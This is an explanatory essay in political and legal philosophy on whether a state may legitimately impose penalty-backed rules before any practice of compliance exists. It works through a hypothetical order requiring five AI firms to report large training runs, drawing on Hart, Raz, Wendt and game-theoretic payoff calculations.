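# Legitimacy of Coercive Regulation Before the Regulated Practice Exists

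## The question and the distinctions it depends on

Coercive regulation is the control of an activity through rules that carry penalties. States often impose such rules after people have carried on the activity for years and settled into a norm for how to do it. Sometimes a state imposes them earlier, before the activity has begun or while nobody in the field follows any rule of that kind. Whether a state may rightly do this is part of an older debate in political philosophy about when some people may force others to comply. It is also a practical question for governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models.

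### An order to five firms

Suppose five firms in a country train large AI models. A training run's size is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. None of the firms has ever reported a run to the government, and no law, industry code or habit has led them to expect one another to do so. The legislature then sets up an agency, which orders every firm to report any run above a certain size within thirty days of starting it, under threat of a fine. A few months later, one firm starts a run well above the threshold and does not report it. The agency learns of the run from a chip supplier and demands that the firm pay the fine.

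The firm's managers may concede that the legislature passed the statute properly and that the agency followed its own procedures, but still object that the first fine is illegitimate because nobody reports. When a tax office fines someone for filing late, it can point to millions of people who file on time and expect others to do the same, but the agency has no such practice to point to. It may answer that all five firms will report once it has collected a fine or two, but then it is justifying the fine by a pattern of behaviour that only the fines would produce. This is the bootstrapping problem, the worry that a rule's legitimacy depends on a practice that only the rule's enforcement could bring about.

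Whether the managers have a good complaint depends partly on what they mean by "legitimate" and partly on what is missing when a practice "does not exist".

### Coercion

Coercion means getting people to act by threatening a penalty, or by physically or legally preventing the alternative. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, calls the two main forms volitional and physical. A robber who demands your money or your life uses volitional coercion, because he gets you to hand over the money yourself. A jailer uses physical coercion, which doesn't require the prisoner to do anything. The agency's order starts as a threat, which turns into force if the firm neither reports nor pays and officials take the money from its bank account. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, the philosopher David Owens draws the same line within state coercion. He separates the sanction, a threat to use force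 on those who do not comply, from the force itself, as when a state seizes a citizen's assets to pay a tax.

A threat differs from an offer. An agency that gave a tax credit to every firm that reported would be offering to make the firms better off, and many theorists would not call that coercion. But saying that a fine makes a firm "worse off" requires a baseline for comparison. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the debate, distinguished two baselines: what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen. Kiener notes that the two often coincide. In a robbery, for example, the victim would normally keep their wallet and also ought to keep it. When a rule is new, only the first baseline is easy to identify. The firm would normally have trained its model and kept its money, but the dispute is over whether it was entitled to do so without telling anyone.

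Philosophers disagree about what "coercion" means. Some hold a "moralised" view, on which a threat is coercive only if it is morally illegitimate. Others count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as coercive, just as a robber's threat is, although the officer may be fully in the right. A question about legitimate coercion needs this second, non-moralised sense, because on the moralised view one would have to show that the fine was wrongful before calling it coercive, which would already answer the question. In the non-moralised sense, calling the fine coercive does not condemn it, but it does mean that somebody owes the firm a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* treats a state's enforcement of law as one of the clearest cases of coercion, and observes that few people think coercion is always unjustified, since no society seems able to do without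 some of it.

### Authority and justified force

A body has de facto authority when it claims a right to rule and much of the population follows it, whether or not it has that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), people obey such a body largely because many of them, or some important group such as its officials, believe it has the right. A body has legitimate authority when it does have the right to rule and its directives bind the people they address. A gang that controls a district through fear alone has power but neither kind of authority.

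On its first day, a new agency has never issued an order that anyone obeyed. The state that created it already has de facto authority, since people pay its taxes and keep to its speed limits. Much of the disagreement about new regulators comes from whether people see the agency's first rule as one more from an established state or as a demand from a body no one has obeyed before.

The same entry distinguishes statuses that people ordinarily group together as "authority." A state has justified force if it is justified in issuing directives and enforcing them, even if nobody has a duty to obey. It may also have a normative power, the ability to create duties by declaring them. When a legislature with this power sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it and a duty not to obstruct its enforcement. A full right to rule includes justified force, the power to create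 duties, and a claim on subjects that they fulfill those duties.

Suppose a firm keeps its run secret and sets money aside for the fine. If the agency is only justified in using force, the firm took a risk and lost, and once it has paid there is little left to hold against it. If the agency also has legitimate authority, the firm breached a duty by staying silent, and people may blame it even after it has paid. Owens makes a similar point with a bank robber, who gives the cashier an excellent reason to hand over the cash but neither creates an obligation to do so nor claims to. Most theorists add that such a duty comes from the source of the order and not from its merits, so a firm that thinks the reporting threshold badly chosen would still have to report, within limits.

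Authority and the right to use force can each exist without the other. In an example Owens borrows from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, my neighbours' bonfire fills my garden with smoke. I have no authority to order them to put it out, yet I may be entitled to make them stop by lighting bonfires of my own. Conversely, a parent may be entitled to tell a child to stay at home without being entitled to lock the door. So a defender of the first fine can argue, as in the bonfire case, that the agency may coerce the firm because of how secrecy affects other people, and leave open whether the firm had a duty to obey.

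Owens thinks that the two rights usually go together because a binding command and a serious threat both take away a person's responsibility for what they do. The commander or the threatener must answer for it instead. If a body is already entitled to take away responsibility by command, one large objection to its doing so by threat no longer applies. Other objections remain, because force injures people and threats frighten them.

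Theorists also differ over whether coercion or authority needs justifying first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein take legitimacy to be about the justification of coercive power. Raz starts from authority, and in *The Problem of Authority* he describes the problem as that of justifying the subjection of one person's will to another's. His own answer, the service conception, is roughly that authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. For those who start from authority, coercion is a back-up. Leslie Green calls the threat of it a "secondary, reinforcing motivation" for use when guidance fails. That picture fits the tax office well but the five firms less well, because at the start the threat may be the firms' main reason to comply.

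### Moral right and public acceptance

Social scientists often use "legitimate" in another way. For the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in it, whatever its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority notes that writers in this tradition may use "legitimate authority" for what political philosophers call de facto authority. Two people who agree on every fact about a new agency can therefore seem to disagree about whether it is legitimate.

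Suppose a poll finds that four in five citizens favour the reporting order. That would go a long way towards making the order legitimate in Weber's sense. It would be at most evidence of legitimacy in the moral sense, because a large majority can approve of wronging a minority as small as five firms. A hostile poll wouldn't settle the moral question either, since people sometimes resent a rule that its makers had every right to impose. David Beetham takes a position between the two, on which legitimacy depends on whether people's own beliefs could justify the power over them, and believing that power legitimate is not enough.

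In *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, Leenes (2026) adds legality as a test. A measure can be lawful and neatly designed and still fail because people ignore it or work around it. Leenes therefore asks separately whether the right body made the measure in the right way, with proper accountability, and whether those it binds think it worth obeying. The first fine is legal by stipulation, but whether it is morally justified is still an open question.

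Weber traced people's belief in a regime's legitimacy to three sources: long tradition, faith in particular leaders, and trust in the legality of the rules. A new rule has no tradition behind it, and few regulators inspire devotion, so a new agency has to rely mostly on people's trust that it acquired its powers legally. Weber also thought that people comply more consistently when they believe a regime is legitimate than when they act from self-interest. If he was right, firms that report only because they fear a fine are likely to stop when they think nobody is checking.

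Legitimacy is also a weaker standard than justice, at least for Rawls, who held that institutions can be legitimate but unjust. The agency might set its threshold clumsily, so that the order covers one firm but not a rival with a slightly smaller run. That would be unfair, but the agency might still have the right to enforce the order until someone amended it.

### Three ways a practice can be missing

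"The practice" can mean the regulated activity or the supporting practice. The regulated activity is what the rule is about, such as training a large model. A supporting practice exists when most of those concerned follow a rule and treat it as a standard for one another. Either can be absent, and a supporting practice can also be present but divided.

**The activity has not begun.** Legislatures banned human reproductive cloning, for example, when no human clone existed. Leenes lists such bans among the rules people turn to when they fear irreversible damage. Daniele Rotolo and colleagues, whose definition of an emerging technology Leenes quotes, say that its most prominent impact lies in the future and is still uncertain and ambiguous. Officials therefore have little evidence to work from. They must guess both the harm and the form the activity will take, and they cannot consult anyone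 who has done it. Such a rule is easy on people in one respect, because nobody has to give up a business they have already built.

**The activity exists, but nobody follows a rule about it.** The five firms are in this position. Evidence is less of a problem because there are real training runs to study, but nobody treats reporting as the thing to do. Thomas Hobbes described the general difficulty in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on coercion, writing that "he that performs first has no assurance the other will perform after". A firm that reports alone may reveal something about its plans while its rivals keep theirs secret. Hobbes's remedy was a power able to compel everyone. That remedy raises the bootstrapping problem, because a power's ability to create a practice does not by itself show that it had the right to do so.

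**People follow rules, but disagree about the standard.** American railways once ran on company time, so a city served by several companies had several times at once. Leenes, drawing on work by Braden Allenby, reports that Buffalo had three at one point and Pittsburgh six. The companies already kept to clocks and timetables, but they lacked a common clock and were slow to give up their own. A state that imposes one standard in such a case builds on an existing habit, so the bootstrapping worry applies much less. The dispute is about who may choose between standards that might serve equally well, and who bears the burden of switching.

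One order can raise all of these difficulties, depending on its details. If the agency sets its threshold above any run attempted so far, it is regulating an activity that has not begun. If two of the five firms already publish figures about their runs but count the operations differently, part of the problem is a disagreement about standards.

### From reporting to prohibition

Regulation includes more than coercion. Leenes uses Karen Yeung's definition, which covers any sustained and focused attempt to address a collective problem by steering some area of social activity. It includes industry codes, prices and speed humps. Rules that a state backs with penalties include four common types, which can be ordered from least to most restrictive.

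| Instrument | What the firm must do | Can officials stop the run beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Tell the agency about the run | No |
| Registration | Put itself or the run on an official list before starting | Only while the entry is incomplete |
| Licensing | Get permission before starting | Yes, by refusing permission |
| Prohibition | Not carry out the run | Yes, the law forbids it and offers no permission |

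The largest step is from registration to licensing, because it changes the default. Leenes describes two opposite attitudes to innovation, one that starts from "may we?" and one that starts from "why not?". A firm under a reporting duty goes ahead unless somebody finds a reason to intervene and a legal power to do it, whereas a firm under licensing must wait until somebody finds reason to let it start, so any official delay keeps it from acting.

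The instruments are ordered by how far each takes the decision away from the firm, not by how heavily it burdens the firm. A duty to hand over trade secrets every week could hurt a firm more than a licence that officials grant in an afternoon. The severity of penalties need not follow the order either, since a state could jail people for failing to report and only fine them for breaking a ban. In practice, one instrument can also work as another. If officials can strike a firm from a register at will, the register works as a licence.

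When a practice does not exist yet, a rule's place in this order affects how easily a state can find out that the rule was a mistake. If the five firms' reports turn out to be useless, the agency can tell from reading them, and the legislature can repeal the duty to report. A mistaken ban on an activity that nobody has begun is harder to detect, because it prevents the experience that would have exposed the mistake.

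## The bootstrapping argument, premise by premise

The managers who object to the first fine can set out their complaint as an argument with five premises:

1. A duty under a social rule needs a supporting practice.
2. Nobody has enough reason to comply with a rule until enough others comply.
3. An authority may only direct people to act on reasons they already have.
4. Force without authority is mere force.
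5. A regulator cannot know what to require before the activity exists.

The argument's conclusion is that the first penalties under a new rule are illegitimate. If people would comply only because of those penalties, it also follows that nobody can rightly bring the practice about.

Two lines of reasoning lead to this conclusion. The first is that none of the five firms reports on the day of the order, so by premise 1 none has a duty to report. A body whose orders create no duties lacks legitimate authority, and by premise 4 its fine is then mere force. The second is that a firm does not have enough reason to report alone (premise 2), and the agency may not order it to do what it lacks reason to do (premise 3), so again the agency has no authority and the fine is mere force. Someone who refutes premise 1 must still deal with premises 2 and 3, or else reject premise 4, on which both lines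 depend. Premise 5 is a separate objection that applies only where the activity has not begun, and even a regulator with undoubted authority would have to answer it.

Later sections test the last three premises. Premise 3 comes from Raz, whose account also contains a reply to it. Premise 4 depends on where a new regulator's right to use force comes from, and premise 5 on how much evidence of harm a state needs before it acts. Premises 1 and 2 concern the practice that does not yet exist.

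### Whether a duty needs a practice

Premise 1 draws mainly on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In a 1958 essay, Hart described obligation as a distinct area of morality whose principles "would lose their moral force unless they were widely accepted" in a social group. He held that legal obligations created by legislation also presuppose a complex social practice. The legal philosopher Leslie Green quotes these passages in *The Normativity of Law* and thinks Hart meant them.

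Some duties plainly work this way. Pushing to the counter in a shop wrongs the people waiting if customers there queue, but it wrongs nobody if everyone crowds round the counter. In that case, a newcomer who insists on queuing alone will not get served.

Philosophers call Hart's account of such a practice the practice theory of rules. *In Defense of Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (Kaplan 2021) states it as two conditions. A rule requiring some behaviour exists in a group if enough members regularly behave that way and enough members take the "internal point of view", treating the pattern as a standard for judging what each person does. Most people walk across the street instead of skipping, but nobody thinks skipping is forbidden, so walking is only a regularity. Most people also cross at the crosswalk, and those who regard jaywalking as forbidden are treating the pattern as a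 rule. *In Defense of the Practice Theory* (Lovett 2019) points out that, as Hart understood conventional rules, general conformity is part of each member's reason for accepting the rule.

This theory is not enough to support the managers' premise 1. That premise makes a practice necessary for a duty, whereas Kaplan presents the two conditions as sufficient for a rule to exist. A rule can also exist without giving anybody a duty. Kaplan's example is a school dress code on an occasion when breaking it would offend no one, cost nothing and raise no moral issue. The code still forbids collarless shirts, but a pupil deciding what to wear has no reason to take it into account.

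Ronald Dworkin and Raz both objected, against Hart, that people can have binding obligations that no practice supports. Adams (2021), in *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law*, discusses Dworkin's example of a vegetarian in a society of meat eaters, who says that nobody has the right to kill animals for food. The vegetarian may be mistaken, but the fact that most people eat meat would not show it. Adams adds that most people plausibly fail in their duties to future generations and to the global poor. If so, those duties exist without a practice of fulfilling them.

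Adams nevertheless thinks the example doesn't undermine Hart's view. Drawing on Derek Parfit, Adams distinguishes what people ought to do because of a rule from what they ought to do because of a reason. A chess player ought to move the bishop diagonally because people made that rule. A selfish person ought to think more about others even if nobody has made a rule requiring it. On this view, the vegetarian is asserting a strong moral reason, and calling it a rule that the meat eaters already have only creates confusion.

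The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the managers much. The agency can agree that no custom of reporting exists and still say that a firm about to start a dangerous run had a strong moral reason to tell somebody. A firm might owe the public some warning, but moral reasons alone don't fix a deadline of thirty days or a threshold in FLOP. The agency needs a rule that people made for those details, and the question becomes whether such a rule can bind before anybody follows it.

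### Which practice has to exist

In a society that has only customs, the answer is no. Adams explains that a custom is a rule of the group because the group generally accepts it, so a custom that nobody accepts is a contradiction. Enacted law can exist without that acceptance. If people in a country evaded taxes and celebrated evasion, the tax code would still be law there. A statute is valid as soon as it is on the books, even if no court applies it for years, and it legally justifies every decision that applies it, which would include the first fine for not reporting.

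Hart did think that law depends on practice, but he had in mind mainly the practice of judges and other officials. Legislatures get their power from other laws, such as a constitution, and as Kaplan points out, this chain of laws cannot go on forever. Hart ended it with the rule of recognition, a shared test that officials actually use to decide what counts as law. He also held that a legal system exists only if people mostly obey its rules. Adams stresses that this requirement applies to the system as a whole, so an individual law can exist even if almost everyone ignores it.

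Hart makes the same point about new authorities with a story about King Rex I and his successor, Rex II. When Rex I dies, nobody has yet obeyed an order from Rex II. If authority came from a habit of obedience to a particular ruler, Rex II's first order could not be law, and every succession would leave a gap until the habit formed. There is no such gap because people already accept the rule under which Rex II takes over. An agency that an established legislature sets up in the accepted way is in the same position as Rex II.

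The managers have already conceded that the order is lawful, so they can reply that Rex II's first decree might be valid law without giving anyone a moral duty. Wendt (2025), in *The Practice Account of Political Authority*, argues that the step from an existing practice to a new duty works in morality too. Wendt uses "political authority" mainly to mean a normative power over everyone in the state's territory, within moral limits.

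Wendt argues that people have a natural right to take part in justifiable conventional practices that secure basic justice and peace, and that this right includes the power to acquire whatever offices and powers those practices offer. Everyone else has a natural duty to respect that right, which includes being liable to have their own duties changed when officeholders use their powers. The rules of such a practice can give state institutions the power to impose duties on everyone. Wendt concludes that people who take office under those rules acquire that power morally as well as legally, and the rest of the population becomes subject to it. Wendt compares this to soccer, whose rules let a coach order a player off the field. If the coach has a moral right to do the job, the player has a moral duty to leave, as well as a duty under the rules.

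Wendt uses "conventional practice" to mean a set of rules that a group widely accepts and internalises, and a legal system counts as one. On this account, the firm can have a moral duty to report on the first day, because the required practice is the legal system, which already exists. Premise 1 is false if it means that every new rule needs a practice of its own.

Wendt says that the natural duty does not include a duty to bring justifiable practices into existence, and asks who would have such a duty. The account therefore helps an agency backed by a working state, but not a body that must build its own following from nothing, such as an international regulator that no treaty has set up. In a passage Wendt quotes, John Rawls went further, holding that people must also help to establish just arrangements where none exist, at least when they can do so at little cost to themselves. A firm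 asked to report alone, with no sign that its rivals will follow, could reasonably say that the cost is not small.

The legal system must also be justifiable, and Wendt deliberately leaves open how good it has to be. With annexed territory in mind, Wendt allows that one part of a larger practice can be justifiable while another is not. If the same holds for agencies, the managers could accept the authority of the courts and the tax office and argue that the reporting scheme alone is not justifiable. But that argument would be about the scheme's merits and would no longer rely on the absence of a practice.

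A sceptic can attack the natural duty. Wendt admits that it is not part of common-sense morality, and calls it a "theoretical postulate" needed to explain how states have authority. That will persuade only those who already believe that some states have it. Wendt adds that everyone has a strong interest in living with basic justice and peace. This is more convincing for courts and police than for reports about computing, since a country can be just and peaceful without such reports. Wendt would presumably reply that a power to make laws covers many things besides peace, provided the laws stay within moral limits.

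### How a barrier can become a norm

Suppose the agency has no such legal system to rely on, or the managers insist on a practice of reporting in particular. A practice may still be able to begin from something that isn't a practice. Green explains how with an example from the philosopher John Searle. Neighbours who want to keep off one another's land build a wall too high to climb. At first it keeps people out physically, and nobody has to decide anything. Over the centuries it decays until people can cross with difficulty, but they stay on their own side because crossing is not worth the trouble. Eventually only a line on the ground is left, and people use it as a guide to who should work which plot. A physical fact has turned into a norm, perhaps without anybody noticing. Green believes that customary legal norms arise in something like this way, and that all other law ultimately rests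 on customary norms.

A fine resembles the half-ruined wall, since it makes silence expensive but not impossible. In a distinction that Green takes from W. D. Falk, it goads people but does not yet guide them. A firm that reports only because silence costs more is being goaded. If its managers later come to think that a responsible developer reports, and criticise a rival that doesn't, the rule has begun to guide them. The line on the ground differs from the wall because, in Searle's account in *Human Social Reality and Language*, institutions create powers which, once people recognise them, give reasons for action that do not depend on what anyone wants. A farmer who would like to plant beyond the line, and could do so without losing anything, now has a reason not to.

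The example removes one worry about bootstrapping, that it might be circular and so impossible. The wall kept people out before anyone respected it, and an agency can collect fines before anyone thinks that firms ought to report. But Searle's neighbours wanted the wall and built it for their own purposes. If one of them had built it across the other's field, it might have decayed into the same respected line, but the builder would still have taken the land. The change from barrier to norm also has no definite date, so if fines became legitimate only when a norm existed, neither the agency nor the firms could say which fine was the first legitimate one.

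### Five firms and a temporary fine

Premise 2, that nobody has enough reason to comply until enough others do, needs to be tested separately, which we can do by assigning numbers to the five firms' choices. Suppose that reporting costs a firm $3 million in staff time and the risk that a rival learns something. If at least four firms report, the agency can compare their runs and issue certificates that customers trust, worth $5 million to each firm that reported. With fewer than four reports, the certificates are worthless. A firm that reports therefore gains $2 million if at least three others also report and loses $3 million if they don't. A firm that doesn't report gets nothing either way.

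Behaviour is stable both when no firm reports and when all five do. A firm that reported alone would lose 3, and a firm that stopped while the others reported would give up 2, so no firm gains by changing course alone in either case. All five would be better off if they all reported, but no firm can bring that about alone.

What a firm should do therefore depends on what it expects. From its point of view the scheme works if at least three of the other four report. If it thinks that each of them will report with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that exactly three do so is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) and the chance that all four do so is *p*⁴. Together these come to 4*p*³ − 3*p*⁴. Reporting pays on average when

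5 × (4*p*³ − 3*p*⁴) − 3 > 0,

which means that the chance of success must be above 0.6. That happens when *p* is above about 0.67. A firm that gives each rival an even chance of reporting puts the scheme's chance of success at only 0.31, and would lose 1.44 on average if it joined. (If the firm expects its rivals to move together, say because one trade body advises them all, it needs to think only that their joining is more than 60 per cent likely.)

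Adding a fine for silence changes the firm's decision if the expected fine is above 3. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if the agency collects a fine of 10 from half of all silent firms, the expected fine is 5. With an expected fine above 3, a silent firm loses more than 3 on average, while a firm that reports loses 3 at worst, so reporting is now best whatever the firm's rivals do. Since its rivals are in the same position, the firm should expect them to report too.

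Once every firm expects the others to report, the agency can drop the fine. A firm with that expectation gains 2 by reporting and nothing by staying silent, and it will keep reporting as long as it puts the probability of each rival reporting above 0.67. The practice can survive one firm staying silent, because four reports are enough, but a second silent firm would make the certificates worthless.

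The agency may not need so large a fine, or one that applies to every firm. With an expected fine of 1, a firm will report if it thinks each rival has more than about a 0.56 chance of reporting. With an expected fine of 2, that threshold falls to about 0.42. If the agency could ensure that just three firms reported, each of the remaining two would gain 2 by reporting, whatever the other did.

That result supports a criticism Wendt makes of other theories of political authority. Some philosophers argue that everyone must be subject to the state because otherwise it could not keep the peace. Wendt replies that a state needs only enough people to comply, whether to avoid punishment, out of laziness or because they think the law is good. Likewise, the need to get certificates working would justify compelling three firms at most. To claim that all five have a duty to report, the agency needs another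 argument, such as Wendt's argument from the existing legal system.

Officials depend on one another as well. Lovett argues that a legal system can exist only if officials' general conformity to its basic rules gives each official sufficient reason to follow them. An inspector who fines a firm relies on a court to uphold the fine and on a bank to hand over the money. In an established state, the inspector can take this for granted. A new state or international body must create confidence among its own officials before it can create any among the firms.

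Premise 2 is nearly right about the first day. Leaving the fine aside, a firm that expects the others to stay silent has no good reason to report. But the firm needs to expect that others will comply, and expectations can change before behaviour does, so an announced fine can work before anyone has paid it. The firm also has a conditional reason to report from the start, because it does better by reporting if the others do too. Premise 2 leaves this reason out, and it matters for premise 3 because an authority that coordinates the firms might be helping them act on a reason they already have.

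The premise also depends on a lone report being useless. If a firm's report of a dangerous run let the agency warn the people at risk, the firm would have a reason to report even if none of its rivals did.

### A benefit that silent firms share

The fine can be temporary only because the certificates go to firms that report. Suppose the agency instead publishes safety lessons from the reports for anyone to read. Reporting still costs 3, but once four firms have reported, the lessons are worth 5 to each of the five firms, including the one that stayed silent.

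If the other four firms report, a firm now gets 2 by reporting and 5 by staying silent. The expectation of full compliance no longer sustains it, because a firm that expects the others to report does better by staying silent. An expected fine above 3 would reduce the payoff from silence to below 2, and the agency would have to keep the fine in place for as long as it wanted every firm to report.

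The table gives the expected fine above which reporting pays, depending on how likely the firm thinks each rival is to report.

| Chance that each rival reports | Fine needed when only reporting firms benefit | Fine needed when all firms benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.77 |
| 0.50 | 1.44 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | None | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | None | 1.54 |
| 1 | None | 3.00 |

When only reporting firms benefit, the fine needed to make a firm report gradually falls to zero as the firm grows more confident that others will report. When all firms benefit, a firm's report makes a difference only if exactly three others report. With fewer, the report is wasted, and with four, the lessons appear without it. The chance that exactly three others report is never above 0.42, so a firm that cannot tell its rivals apart never gains on average by reporting without a fine. As the rivals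 become certain to report, the fine needed to make the last firm report rises back to 3.

The scheme can be stable without a fine if four particular firms report and the fifth does not. Each of the four knows that the lessons would disappear if it stopped, and the fifth is happy to get them without reporting. The firms would quarrel over which of them is the fifth. But the lessons need only four reports, so the agency cannot defend a permanent fine on all five just by saying that the scheme would otherwise collapse. It has to appeal to a margin for error or to fairness.

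Hart argues from fairness, in a passage Wendt quotes, that people who restrict their own liberty under common rules have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. In a working scheme, the four reporting firms could claim this right against the fifth. Wendt objects that fairness binds only those who voluntarily accept the benefits, and the fifth firm may never have asked for the lessons. Also, on the scheme's first day nobody has reported or benefited, so no firm can yet complain that another is taking advantage of it. Fairness therefore cannot justify the first fine, though it might justify one in the scheme's fifth year.

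The firms may have more reason to report than these sums include. Turturea (2011), in *Can Interdependent Reasoning Help Provide a Solution to the Problem*, discusses Christopher McMahon's "principle of collective rationality". McMahon offers it for many-person prisoner's dilemmas, where each person does better by defecting but everyone does worse if all defect. Under the principle, each person should compare the result if everyone cooperates with the best they could get if everyone defected. The firms would compare 2 with 0, so each has a reason to report, regardless of what it could gain as the only silent firm. If McMahon is right, premise 2 understates the firms' reasons. But a firm that accepts the principle may still doubt that its rivals do, and it loses 3 if it is the only one to follow it.

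Turturea also argues that mutual expectations can support cooperation in such cases if people have cooperative dispositions. For example, if a firm disliked taking advantage of the others enough to count it as a loss of more than 3, staying silent while the others reported would be worth less than 2 to it. It would then report whenever it was confident that the others would, just as it does when only reporting firms get certificates. The attitude in Hart's account of a practice therefore matters. Firms that think only about money need a permanent fine, but firms that regard reporting as a standard and think badly of those who ignore it may be able to do without one.

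### Coordination, assurance and free riding

How much coercion a new rule needs depends on why people are not already following it. One way to find out why is to ask whether a firm would comply if it were certain that the other four would.

In a coordination problem, each company is glad to do what the others do, and would have done it earlier if it had known their plans. The railways' rival clocks were a problem of this kind. Each company needs to match the others, and a believable announcement of one standard may be enough. A fine matters mainly when the companies disagree about whose standard to adopt.

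In an assurance problem, such as the one with certificates, a firm would comply if it were sure the others would. It holds back because silence is safe, while it would lose 3 by reporting if too few others did. A temporary fine solves this by penalizing silence, but the agency could instead make reporting safe by promising a little more than 3 to every firm that reports if fewer than four do. Each firm would then do better by reporting whatever the others did, and if all of them reported, the agency would pay nothing. The agency therefore owes the managers an explanation for beginning with a threat. It might say that it had no money for the guarantee, or that the firms wouldn't have believed the promise.

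In a free-rider problem, such as the one with published lessons, a firm that was certain the other four would publish would stay silent. Neither an announcement nor a guarantee will get it to publish, and a temporary fine works only while it lasts. The bootstrapping worry is more serious for such rules. If the first fine has to get its legitimacy from a later practice that can survive without fines, and the firms never develop the attitudes that would sustain one, then its legitimacy depends on something that will never exist.

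### Full compliance with a bad rule

Even when a practice continues without enforcement, that is little evidence that the rule was worth imposing. Suppose the agency's certificates are useless, but customers come to take them as a sign of safety. Reporting costs a firm 3 and brings it nothing, except that once its rivals have certificates, a firm without one loses customers worth 5. An expected fine above 3 gets every firm to report. When the agency withdraws the fine, they all continue, because reporting costs each firm 3 and stopping would cost it 5. Every firm is then 3 worse off than before the agency existed, but any firm that stopped reporting alone would be worse off still.

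An outsider could not tell this scheme from the good one by watching the firms. In both, every firm reports without a fine, and any firm that stopped would be 2 worse off.

A rule can also be good for everyone who follows it and bad for others. With the original numbers, the certificates could be worth 5 because the reports let the firms learn one another's plans and quietly divide up the market. All five firms would welcome the rule and follow it without any threat, but their customers would pay higher prices.

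This is consistent with the views of philosophers who connect rules with practice. Green counts as a norm anything that people use as a standard to guide conduct, and adds that only some norms are justified. Wendt holds that a practice must be justifiable to give anyone authority, however widely people accept it. An agency can point to five years of full reporting to show that people came to follow its rule, but to defend the first fine, it must also show that there was good reason to want the practice the fine created.

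## Raz on authority and reforms that only coercion can launch

Premise 3 of the managers' argument, that an authority may only direct people to act on reasons they already have, resembles a claim in Joseph Raz's service conception of authority. But Raz counts more things as reasons than the managers do, and his account allows for rules that nobody follows yet.

### Following an authority that knows better

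Raz set out the service conception of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and revised it twenty years later in *The Problem of Authority*. In the revised version, a body has legitimate authority over a person on some matter if two conditions hold. The normal justification condition is that the person would conform better to reasons that already apply to them by trying to follow the body's directives than by not trying. The independence condition is that, on this matter, conforming to those reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

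Safety regulations are a simple case. In *The Obligation to Obey*, Raz (1985) imagines that the tools he uses at work could injure passers-by. Government experts, whose judgment is much more reliable than his, have set rules about which equipment he may use, and he concludes that he has a duty to follow them. Preventing injuries is more important than deciding for himself which equipment to use. The independence condition would fail for a choice such as whom to marry, even if a government office had a better record of choosing spouses for people than they had themselves.

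These reasons need not depend on what a person cares about. A worker who is indifferent to passers-by still has a reason not to injure them. The five-firm example counted only money, but on Raz's account a danger to outsiders also gives a firm a reason to report, whether or not its managers care.

A legitimate directive also pre-empts some of the subject's own reasons, which means the subject should act on the directive in place of those reasons rather than weigh it alongside them. Suppose a worker must choose between two pieces of equipment on each of 100 jobs. The worker's judgment would be right on 80 jobs, and the regulations are right on 95. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two disagree about 23 jobs, and the regulations are right about 19 of those. A worker who always follows the regulations gets 95 jobs right, while one who overrides them in half of the disagreements, picked at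 random, gets 87.5 right on average. Overriding the regulations improves the results only if the worker can tell which disagreements they are likely to be right about.

Pre-emption covers only the reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account, so a worker may drop the approved tool to pull someone out of a fire. It is harder to say whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds, such as an agency order that covers student projects because its drafter left three zeros off the threshold. Raz did not decide this question in 1986. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of "Obey"*, reports that Raz later called it a question about jurisdiction, and objects that a mistake in judgment, even a clear one, does not normally put a decision outside an authority's jurisdiction. A new agency needs an answer more than an old one does, because nobody has yet had a chance to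 find its drafting errors.

Raz also holds that even in a just state, nobody has a duty to do everything the law demands, and that how far the duty extends varies from person to person. The agency might therefore have authority over four of the firms on some safety question but not over the fifth, if the fifth understands the question better than the agency does.

### Nested reasons

The managers could reply that even a conscientious firm has no prior reason to report within thirty days rather than sixty, or at one threshold rather than another. Raz answers this kind of objection with the example of tax. Before a tax law exists, nobody has a reason to pay the government exactly $8,412. But people may well have a general reason to help pay for public services, and that reason supports having a law that fixes each person's share. Once the law exists, a taxpayer who owes $8,412 acts on the general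 reason by paying it. The specific reason is "nested" within the general one.

The reporting order can work in the same way. A firm's general reason to warn people of a serious danger doesn't specify a deadline or a number of operations, but it supports a rule that does. Raz rejects premise 3 if it requires a prior reason for the exact act. He accepts it if it requires only a general reason, but the managers must then show that the firms have no such reason.

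Sometimes they could show this. In the scheme where the agency's certificates were useless, each firm kept reporting only because its rivals did. The firms had no general reason that covered the order, so on Raz's account the agency had no authority, however fully they complied. In the scheme that helped the firms divide up the market, every firm gained, but each also had a moral reason not to cheat its customers, and the order led it away from that reason. Raz's test can therefore be used to distinguish schemes that look identical when we observe only compliance, but applying it requires knowing the firms' reasons.

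Nesting also explains why the law can matter more for new activities than for old wrongs. In Raz's view, a decent person already has better reasons than the law for not committing murder, and would be insulted by the suggestion that he refrains out of respect for the law. A duty to obey the law against murder adds nothing to the moral duty. The law can add something where morality leaves the details open. Raz's typical cases are taxes, car standards and rules for protecting the environment, and a reporting threshold is of the same kind.

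### Force before authority

Much of what governments do is coordinate people, and Raz holds that a body can have political authority over coordination only if people follow it. Even a wise committee can't get drivers to keep to one side of the road if nobody listens to it, so no driver would do better by following it. Raz also claims that governments of the kind we know must have a right to use force and must use it effectively. He leaves open when force is rightful.

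Together, these claims create a circular problem for a new regulator. It has no authority over coordination until people follow it. If they will follow it only under threat of force, it needs a right to use force. But if only a body with authority can have that right, the regulator can never legitimately begin.

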